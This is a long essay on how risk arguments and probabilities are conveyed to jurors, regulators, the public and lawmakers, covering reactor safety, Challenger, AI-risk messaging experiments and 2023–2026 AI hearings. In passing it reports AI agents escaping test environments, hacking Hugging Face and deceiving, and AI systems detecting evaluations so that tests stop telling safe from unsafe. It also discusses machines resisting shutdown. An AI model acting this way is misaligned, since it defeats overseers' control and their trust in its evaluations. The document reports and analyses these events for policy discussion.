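Explaining likelihood ratios to jurors doesn't seem to help much. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed people videos of an expert's testimony, with or without an explanation, and worked out the ratio each person had used. For example, someone whose odds go from 1:1,000 to 1:10 has used a ratio of 100. The explanation slightly increased the share of people whose ratio matched the expert's, but it didn't reduce the share whose answers fitted the prosecutor's fallacy.

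These results support the Court of Appeal's doubts about a short lesson in Bayes' theorem, but they don't show that common sense does better. In *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 papers and concluded that the research hasn't yet answered that question.

### Reactors and meteorites

Safety regulators face a harder version of the juror's problem because they have to judge accidents that haven't happened yet. In October 1975 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), directed by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen. For each initial fault, such as a burst pipe, his team listed the safety systems that might then work or fail. They multiplied the probabilities along each path, much as a reader multiplies the probabilities of the premises in a conjunctive argument. They estimated that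 a given reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years.

The study ran to thousands of pages, so most readers relied on its executive summary. The summary compared reactors with familiar dangers such as air crashes, fires and hurricanes, and with meteorites. It estimated that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people about once in a million years, about as often as a meteorite strike would.

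The comparison was easy to remember but left out most of the harm. It counted only deaths soon after an accident and omitted cancer deaths years later. The full study estimated that the worst accident it considered would cause about 3,300 early deaths, followed by about 1,500 cancer deaths a year for decades. Meteorites cause no such delayed deaths. The summary also placed the risk of reactors, which was calculated, beside the risk of air crashes, which came from counting recorded deaths.

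The physicist Harold Lewis led a group that reviewed the study for the NRC and reported in September 1978. The group thought the method was an advance and recommended using it more widely. But it couldn't tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, and it said the study had greatly understated their margins of error. It also found the full report so hard to follow that outsiders struggled to check it, and said the summary described the report's contents poorly.

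Independence was again a problem. Two pumps that each fail one time in 100 will both fail one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but one time in 100 if whatever stops one also stops the other. When Rasmussen's team didn't know how closely failures were linked, they often took a middle value, the square root of the product of the two extremes, which here is one in 1,000. The review group saw little justification for this rule. Linked failures had occurred in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, when a worker using a candle to look for air leaks started a fire that disabled several safety systems at once.

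In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. About ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. The full study had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, but a legislator who had read only the comparison with meteorites wouldn't have known to ask about them.

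### A glass of ice water

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber O-rings were supposed to form a seal. The physicist Richard Feynman was a member of the presidential commission investigating the accident. At a televised hearing two weeks after the launch, he squeezed a piece of O-ring rubber in a clamp and put it in ice water. When he released it, the rubber didn't spring back for several seconds.

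Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, already knew this. In August 1985 the company had told NASA that an O-ring kept contact with a moving metal surface at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F hadn't regained it after ten minutes. The night before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, its engineers used 13 charts to argue against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers challenged the argument, partly because an O-ring had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

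The commission found no clear link between temperature and O-ring damage when it looked only at the flights with damage, but a link appeared when it added the flights without damage. O-rings had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated from the flight history that the joints had at least a 13 per cent chance of failing catastrophically at 31°F, compared with about 2 per cent at 60°F.

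Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, later argued that a single chart of damage against temperature might have prevented the launch. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, and several co-authors replied that Tufte had confused air temperature with O-ring temperature, and that the engineers didn't have all the data his chart required. Boisjoly testified that managers had asked him to quantify his concerns and that he couldn't, so a formal estimate might have helped the side that wanted to wait in that meeting.

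Feynman's demonstration was accurate but covered only one step of the argument. It showed that cold rubber is slow to recover, but not how often the joint would leak or at what temperature the risk became unacceptable. Thiokol's figures for three temperatures came closer to answering those questions. Feynman's audience already knew that the shuttle had exploded, so the demonstration's success doesn't show that it would have persuaded managers under pressure to launch.

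In an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman described another disagreement, over the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Estimates ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Readers can check that version against what they know, since no rocket had come close to such a record. A comparison with meteorites that kill 1,000 people is harder to check, because few people have any sense of how often that happens.

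### Notation or assumptions?

Notation made it harder for people to object in *Collins* and in the reactor study. A lawyer who couldn't follow the product rule was poorly placed to challenge it, and few outsiders could work through Rasmussen's report. In both *Collins* and Clark's trial, the people presenting the figures made their mistake before the multiplication, when they assumed that linked events were independent. In *Collins*, they also had no evidence for the figures. Someone reading a chain of premises about AI can check for both problems by asking where each number comes from and whether it already allows for the premises before it.

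Writing out the reasoning also made it possible to find the errors. The California court could show exactly where the prosecutor's conclusion stopped following from his figure, and Harold Lewis's group could identify a rule it didn't trust. NASA's managers gave no comparable calculation for their estimate of 1 in 100,000, so Feynman could check little besides the estimate itself.

All these cases are famous because something went wrong. Appeal courts hear from defendants whom juries have convicted, and commissions investigate disasters. Courts don't write landmark opinions about DNA statistics that experts explained correctly and juries understood. The NRC later used probabilistic risk assessment widely, in decisions that rarely made the news. Judging formal arguments by their best-known failures therefore repeats the mistake of studying only the shuttle flights with damaged O-rings, and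 there is no complete list of the court and regulatory cases where nothing went wrong.

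## What have experiments with AI risk messages found?

Several groups have tested messages about AI risk by deciding in advance who would read what and then counting every result, or by doing something close to this. This method lets researchers avoid studying only the famous failures. Most of the groups measured persuasion, and they disagree about whether a message to the public should mention extinction.

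### Ten arguments and a decoy

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the largest. Participants gave their P(doom), read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their P(doom) again. In the largest poll, 65 per cent gave the same answer both times, 20 per cent raised their estimate and 15 per cent lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points from 24 per cent.

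One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the decoy claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Readers rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was the third worst at raising P(doom). Average ratings for all eleven were between 2 and 3 out of 5. With only about 45 readers per argument, the exact order could be due to chance, but readers clearly did not find the real arguments much more compelling than the decoy. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their P(doom) from 26 per cent to 0.

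In the first poll, AI Impacts printed counterarguments below each argument. Afterwards, 21 people had lowered their P(doom), 7 had raised it and 12 had not changed it. In later rounds without counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. The poll didn't measure understanding, and the people who read both sides may have understood the debate better, so these results alone don't show that a campaign leaflet should leave out the objections.

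The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective message at raising P(doom). It told readers that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5 per cent. A commenter on the post suggested that this figure lowered people's estimates, since many had started higher. If so, the poll counted a sensible response to new information as a failure to persuade.

### How the question changes the answer

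AI Impacts had people give their estimates by choosing a button, moving a slider or typing a number. Those who used buttons gave substantially lower starting estimates than the others, perhaps because buttons marked "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, but some of those changes were probably accidental, because it is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice.

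The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in a survey it published in 2023. College graduates gave a median probability of 2 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so either could have caused the drop.

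Few people can hold both beliefs, and many probably had no fixed estimate before they were asked. A legislator who hears that the public estimates the risk at some percentage should therefore ask to see the question. Researchers can still compare groups that answered in the same format, but a rise of a few points is weak evidence that anyone's beliefs have changed.

### Before and after

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of these risks, ran ten early surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch participants. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video, and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, and videos raised it more than articles did.

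There was no comparison group. The Observatory also classed any rise as a success and treated a fall the same as no change. By that rule, AI Impacts' largest poll would count as a success with 20 per cent of its readers, even though nearly as many showed a fall.

A more recent survey has the same weakness. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. After a 13-minute talk, the Harvard physics teacher Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience then asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report that 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended answered the survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment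 rose from the 40–60 per cent range to 60–80 per cent.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to weigh the counterarguments. But only two experts changed their answers, so the fall among experts could easily be due to chance. The rest of the pattern is consistent with people who already knew the arguments hearing little new.

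The audience was unusual in that 93 per cent already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in 2023 and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who had just listened to Soares may also have felt some pressure to agree with him.

Survey respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so their answers are conditional probabilities. Someone who answers 70 per cent, but thinks there is an even chance that governments will step in and remove the danger, puts the overall risk at 35 per cent. A headline that the audience "put the risk at 70 per cent" would omit that condition.

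### What AI experts have heard of

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, after emailing 1,090. Only 21 per cent said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. If most of these specialists don't know the term well, a briefing for legislators shouldn't use it without an explanation.

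The people least familiar with such terms were also the least worried, so Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But the link was weak (a correlation of −0.23 between knowing this term and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated), and it could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Also, 51 per cent of respondents agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so some accepted a version of the idea without knowing its name.

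Field also randomly assigned participants one of four readings. Three were warnings, including a vivid near-future scenario and an excerpt by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. None of the readings clearly changed people's views, but only 87 people reached this part of the survey, so it could have missed a modest effect. The sceptics and worried experts in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* had much more time to argue, and neither side changed its views much.

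### Jobs, children or extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case against talking about extinction. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, and their stated aim is to mobilise the public to demand action on AI risk. In October 2025 the team tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages and asked which was most compelling and which was least.

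Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality and mental health did worse. Messages about extinction came last overall. They were last or second-last in most groups, but fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to people avoiding reminders of death, underestimating exponential growth and engaging more with things that touch their own lives. They cite other research for each explanation but didn't test any of them. They acknowledge that people in their focus groups rarely connected worries about their own jobs to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme people find most compelling may therefore not be the one most likely to lead them to political action.

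Three messages are also a small sample of what a writer could say about a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health. A better or worse message about extinction might have changed the average for that theme too.

### The case for mentioning extinction

Ranking the 18 messages can't show whether the extinction message made people more likely to sign a petition, because it would have ranked last even if all 18 had done so. To find out, researchers need a comparison group that reads nothing about the risk.

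Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, ran an experiment with 1,200 Americans that compared a control group with people who read one of three articles saying that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about solutions, and one moved from fear to hope. All three increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, and 9 per cent of its readers called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

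The frightening article was more persuasive, which wouldn't be expected if people simply shut out reminders of death. But readers also found it less credible than the other articles. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

Another worry is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, or saw no headlines. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout, participants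 worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but points out that funding and regulators' attention could still shift towards catastrophe.

Honesty is another reason to mention extinction. A writer who supports a law because of the risk of extinction misleads readers by mentioning only jobs. Everyday concerns may also lead readers to support different measures. Someone who joins a campaign to protect children from chatbots may want age limits, which would do little to stop an AI system from taking over. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday concerns will create demand for broader safety measures, but their survey didn't test whether they do.

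Campaigners can argue that people don't need to accept the risk of extinction to support AI safety laws. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which people reacted moment by moment to a script. In the first round, participants supported six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Liberals found warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

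For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Participants then found future catastrophe much more plausible. Engagious also changed other parts of the script and doesn't say how many people took part, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the incident. A true story also shows only that such a thing can happen, not how often it does or whether a similar failure could lead to the loss of human control.

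Many people who believe in the danger don't give it priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since it would include a voter who ranked AI third. Still, the poll suggests that persuading more people that the risk is real may do little by itself to make them give it priority, much as Coleman and colleagues' lesson in expected value left priorities unchanged.

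### Does it matter whether AI "thinks"?

Writers who restate a theorem in words often have to choose a verb such as "wants" or "seeks", and critics worry that these verbs make readers imagine a humanlike mind. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested that worry with 815 Americans. Most of them read seven or eight pages about either recommendation systems or the models behind chatbots. Depending on the version, they read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

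The researchers compared how the two versions changed 13 measures of opinion, including whether people would lose control of AI and who is to blame when it does harm. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no difference on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other. Writers can therefore worry less that one humanlike verb will frighten readers. But the texts were neutral explainers, and nobody has run the same comparison on an argument that AI will seek power, where the humanlike verb "seek" is part of the claim.

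Another 97 people read a packet of warnings that the researchers labelled "Doomsday". Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The drop in confidence is less certain because the questions about testing were different before and after. The result was inconclusive for loss of human control, the subject closest to the arguments about power-seeking. The packet may have made readers more pessimistic about AI without convincing them that people would lose control of it.

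### Putting the reader in the story

A story can make a remote danger feel personal. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built an AI system that asks people about their lives, starts a story in which an event affects them, and suggests phrases as they write the rest. They tested it on cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and a cyberattack against satellites (894 people), not on AI risk. Some participants wrote their own story with the system, some read a story by an expert on the same issue, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

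The table gives the effect of writing a personal story, in standard deviations.

| | Science funding | Satellite cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 | 0.67 |

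An effect of 0.36 would put the average writer above about 64 per cent of the people who read the expert's story. Closeness rose by almost the same amount on both subjects, but support for the policy rose much more for satellites. The 0.10 rise for science funding could be due to chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because satellite security divides people less. They also changed how they measured support between the two experiments, which makes the effect sizes harder to compare. With AI risk, the effect on support could be as large as it was for satellites or as small as it was for science funding.

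In the science funding comparison, the writers imagined waiting 14 months to see a specialist, while the readers read a story about a girl whose cancer was cured. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from the plots.

A personal story also begins with the event already happening, so it doesn't show how likely the event is. Someone could use the same system to make a one-in-a-billion disaster feel close. After writing about life under an AI takeover, an aide might care more about the subject but still be unable to name any premise of Carlsmith's argument.

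Stories may be more useful for showing people what could go wrong. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), researchers sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types. Without a story, about 79 per cent of the answers fell into three types, including worse health and loss of privacy. By a standard measure of variety, these answers were as diverse as if they had been spread evenly over about 5 types. The equivalent number rose to about 8 with a story and 13 with a story and a discussion. A longer list of harms helps people decide what to look for, though some may be far-fetched.

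### Nobody seems to have tested understanding

No published experiment appears to have given readers the same AI risk argument with and without notation, or to have used a scored test to measure how well people understand such an argument. AI Impacts came close to the second by asking "Do you understand this argument?", but the answers only show whether people felt they understood it.

Readers can feel sure, or agree with each other, and still be wrong. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read the step-by-step reasoning that AI models write out and tried to pick out which steps actually depended on which. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Even when a large majority chose the same answer, it was right only 40 per cent of the time. These texts are a poor match for Carlsmith's premises, which he arranged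 for readers to follow. But the researchers could tell that readers were wrong only because they had correct answers to compare with.

The other measures have similar gaps. Kestin and Soares found that newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, and interpret the rise as a sign of greater clarity. But newcomers might equally have become more confident in an argument they had misheard. Field asked experts to rate their own familiarity with terms, but not to explain any of them.

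Hou and colleagues gave everyone a reading test and excluded people who scored below 7 out of 9. The test showed who had paid attention, but the researchers didn't use the scores to compare the two versions. If one version was harder to follow, excluding the people who failed could have hidden some of the difference.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the reasons people gave for rejecting the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. It found that 8.8 per cent said AI would stay under our control, and 5 per cent said it couldn't do harm because it wasn't sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough. The appeal to sentience may point to a misunderstanding, since the off-switch game and the power-seeking theorems don't require a machine to be sentient. But the statement gives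 no premises, so these answers don't show whether people would misunderstand the formal arguments if they read them.

A proper test would have to distinguish between what readers learned from the text and what they already assumed. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make economic choices and to predict what an AI system would choose for a human user. On average, their predictions were much closer to people's own choices than to the AI system's. Likewise, a reader of the off-switch game who would wait for permission herself might say that the robot will too. To catch this, a researcher could change the numbers so that the robot does better by ignoring its owner, then ask again whether it will wait.

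In a simple experiment, researchers could randomly assign people to read Carlsmith's argument in words, in symbols or in both, then ask them to restate a premise, say what it assumes, and work out how halving one probability changes the overall probability. They could ask separately whether readers believed the argument and trusted its author. With about 390 readers per version, they would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in correct answers. The three versions would need fewer than 1,200 people in total, about a ninth of the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited to study headlines.

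## How have AI risk arguments been put to lawmakers?

At hearings, lawmakers often restate an argument minutes after a witness has made it, so the transcripts give some idea of what the lawmakers understood.

On 25 July 2023, AI researchers Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Five senators attended, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Hearing 118-108* (2023). Russell had co-written a formal argument, the off-switch paper, but he made his case to the senators in prose.

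### Russell's argument without equations

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* starts with a definition of intelligence that Russell says AI took from philosophy and economics. It calls machines intelligent "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives". The formal idea of expected value appears only in the phrase "can be expected to".

People supply the objectives, such as checkmate for a chess program, and the machine works out how to reach them. If the objective is wrong, a more capable machine will be better at achieving the wrong thing. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. He illustrates it without retelling the myth, using the example of social media, where algorithms given the goal of getting clicks learn to manipulate users. His evidence for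 this is theory and simulation, because companies hadn't let researchers run large experiments.

His second argument is about language models, which companies train to imitate human writing. People write with goals, such as persuading someone or getting married, and a model may pick up those goals. Nobody can look inside the model to check whether it has. The story of Midas doesn't fit this case, because nobody gave the model a badly worded wish. A senator who remembered only Midas might conclude that careful instructions would solve the problem.

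| Idea in the formal work | Russell's version | What the reader can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| An agent maximises expected utility | Machines act to achieve their objectives | How much better or worse each outcome is |
| Power helps with most goals | Smarter systems can block interference, gain resources and deceive people | How many goals, and in which environments |
| A robot that doubts its objective has reason to accept being switched off | A footnote about "assistance games" | The whole argument |

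In the second row, Russell writes "can" where a campaigner might write "will", which is careful given the dispute over how far the power-seeking theorems predict behaviour. But the only reason he gives in that sentence to expect such behaviour is that it would serve the machine's objective.

Assistance games are the family of models that includes the off-switch game. In a footnote, Russell calls them a general framework for provably safe AI, but adds that the technology isn't ready for a law to require it. That is a sensible reason not to explain them to senators, but leaving them out makes his own proposals harder to understand. One would make companies build in a "demonstrably effective" way to terminate a system. A reader who doesn't know the off-switch game will probably picture a button and ask whether it works, without asking whether the machine has a reason to stop anyone from pressing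 it.

To correct a likely misreading, Russell writes in another footnote that films have taught people to fear machines becoming conscious, when the problem is their competence, as it is for a chess player losing to a better program.

In his testimony, Russell also makes the decision-theoretic claim that it is far better to prepare now and turn out to have time to spare than to prepare too late. This holds if the burden of preparing is small compared with the loss and preparing actually lowers the risk, but he doesn't quantify either condition. He does value the benefits of general-purpose AI, at about 14 quadrillion dollars, to explain why investors won't stop by themselves. A senator who tried to compare expected values would have had no figure for the danger to set against that one.

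### Bourgon's three steps

Four months later Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a Senate forum a shorter and bleaker argument. Bourgon (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, says that developers will probably soon build AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks, and that people will lose control of it if developers understand it about as well as they understand AI today. He adds that the United States can act now to reduce the risk.

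The second step states a conditional probability in words, and the strength of the claim changes from page to page. In the summary, a loss of control "will result". Later it is "the likely outcome", and human extinction is the "most likely outcome" of building such AI before anyone solves alignment. "Will" means 100 per cent or close to it, "likely" means more than half, and the most likely of several outcomes could have a probability of 40 per cent. If Bourgon had written the claim as P(loss of control | current understanding), he would have had to give a value or a range, though he could also have put a percentage in the English sentence.

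A senator could accept the whole step and still feel safe because she expects researchers to solve alignment first. Bourgon answers that the research could take several generations.

Bourgon uses the history of other species instead of theorems about power. He writes that humans have driven many species extinct without hostility, because human goals conflicted with those species' interests. The comparison shows that harm doesn't require malice, which is hard to convey with an equation, but it doesn't show that an AI system's goals would conflict with ours. To argue that they would, he relies on the claim that developers "grow" these systems rather than build them, and find only trillions of numbers when they look inside.

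Neither man gave a numerical probability of catastrophe. That may have been wise, since about half of British MPs got the coin-toss question wrong, but it left senators unable to tell how much the two disagreed about the risk.

### What the senators repeated

Russell had compared humanity's response to early warnings about AI with an out-of-office reply to an email from aliens announcing their arrival. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing, immediately responded, "We have to be back in the office to answer that email," and called the email a blaring siren. Senators did not take up Russell's reference to King Midas or his definition of intelligence in the same way.

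In his own description of the danger, Blumenthal imagined an AI deciding "on its own" that Joe Biden shouldn't be the next president, or that someone should contaminate Washington's water. In Russell's argument, a machine does harm while pursuing an objective that people gave it or that it absorbed from them. Blumenthal's machine has no objective and turns on people anyway. He had the conclusion right, but policymakers who relied on his version would look for hostile machines and might miss a dangerous one that was doing what it was told.

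Blumenthal had also mentioned, in his opening statement, a device that is "in effect programmed to resist any turning off". Russell's point, as in his remark about fetching the coffee, is that nobody has to program this resistance. "In effect" may mean that Blumenthal understood this, or he may have thought that an engineer would add the resistance deliberately. Only a follow-up question could have settled which he meant, and witnesses at a hearing do not question the senators.

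He also understated the witnesses' uncertainty when he told them they all seemed to agree that superhuman AI was "not decades away" but perhaps a couple of years. Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for AI that could help people make biological weapons. Bengio said human-level AI might take a few years or a couple of decades, and Russell had written that the missing breakthroughs were very hard to predict.

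Bengio did offer one figure, saying he thought the right regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100. He didn't give the starting probability, so the size of the benefit is unclear. If the probability started at 50 per cent, the regulation would lower it by 49.5 percentage points, fifty times the 0.99-point reduction from a starting probability of 1 per cent.

All three witnesses had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so the senators heard no one dispute that risk. Josh Hawley spent much of his time asking Amodei where companies make AI chips and what would happen if China invaded Taiwan.

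### Witnesses who doubt the risk

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, says its briefings led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The witnesses ControlAI (2026) names include Bourgon, the physicist Max Tegmark and two of its own staff. Everyone on the list has warned publicly about the dangers of AI. The list is partial and comes from an interested party, so it isn't evidence that the committees heard only one side.

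At a US House roundtable on 16 April 2026, Representative Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on Rep. Dave Min's website. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He also wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously.

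Atkinson's answer may not contradict people who worry about extinction, though it sounds as if it does. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could truthfully give the same answer, and so could someone who puts it at zero. Carlsmith, when he made his original estimate, didn't think AI was going to kill us either. Crane could have learned more by asking how likely Atkinson thought extinction was and which step of the argument Atkinson rejected.

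Some lawmakers have their own doubts. The post *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes Politico's reporting on Representative Jay Obernolte, who then chaired the House task force on AI. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, he said more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced models were so dangerous. His co-chair, Ted Lieu, said fear of these models wasn't enough to justify legislation. Before writing a law, he wanted someone to name the "threat or the harm" it would prevent.

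Lieu, who has a degree in computer science, had already signed a statement about the risk of extinction, but as a legislator he asked for more than an expression of concern.

### September 2026

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The details came out in September, as did warnings from Anthropic's researchers. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency".

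Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a sentence Hawley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that three Anthropic researchers saw a "greater than 10% chance" of AI killing everyone within a decade. He included the probability, the event and the period, but gave no reason to believe the figure other than who had stated it.

Other senators also relied on who was giving the warning. Schiff (2026), in *The Race to Stop an AI From Destroying Mankind*, presented the danger as a warning from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bernie Sanders, quoted in Common Dreams, said that "the very people building this technology" admit that it could threaten humanity's future. Such warnings are reasonable evidence, since people seldom exaggerate the dangers of their own product, though sceptics reply that they also advertise how powerful the product is. Senators can cite these warnings without knowing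 any premises of the argument for AI risk.

Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face breach. Private briefings let senators ask basic questions without embarrassment, but they leave no transcript to check.

A public hearing followed on 30 September. Hawley, who chaired it, offered a rule "in layman's terms": "if you break it, you pay for it." Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Altman declined to appear. Hawley's rule suits the Hugging Face breach, which had an identifiable victim and a company that could pay. Like the comparison with insurance, it doesn't cover extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. It could still help if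 the fear of lawsuits over smaller harms made companies more careful.

Some witnesses begin with the risk of extinction. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, instead began by saying that policymakers need reliable facts about "what we have actually observed from AI systems" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, testified for five minutes. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives one probability, his guess of about 50 per cent that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028. A distracted listener could easily mistake this for the chance of disaster, for which he gave no figure.

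Kokotajlo also said that AI systems can increasingly detect when people are testing them, so their behaviour in tests will soon provide "almost no evidence" about how they will behave elsewhere. Statisticians would express this with Bayes' theorem. Suppose that 99 per cent of safe systems pass a test and 20 per cent of dangerous ones do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is safe by about 5. If dangerous systems learn to recognise the test and 95 per cent of them pass, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.04. Kokotajlo conveyed this accurately without symbols, but he left out the pass rate for dangerous systems, which nobody knows.

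His comparisons were easier to remember. He said that companies may think they have fixed a problem when they have only applied "duct tape that will fall off later". Five days later, former AI insiders testified to the New York City Council, and Fortune used the duct tape comparison in the headline of its report. Gioino (2026) adds in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that witnesses from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how big the risk is.

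"More likely than not" is a better phrase for lawmakers than "high risk" because it means a probability above 50 per cent, and lawyers already know it as the usual standard of proof in civil cases. But it doesn't distinguish a 51 per cent chance from a 95 per cent chance.

The breach gave lawmakers the concrete harm that Rep. Ted Lieu had asked for. *AI models are escaping their cages*, an article on his House website, argues for a kill switch by citing what OpenAI's models did during four days on the internet, and points out that a human who did the same would have committed a felony. This argument requires no estimate of the chance of extinction, though the incident may not be why Lieu changed his emphasis.

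### Briefing 70 parliamentarians

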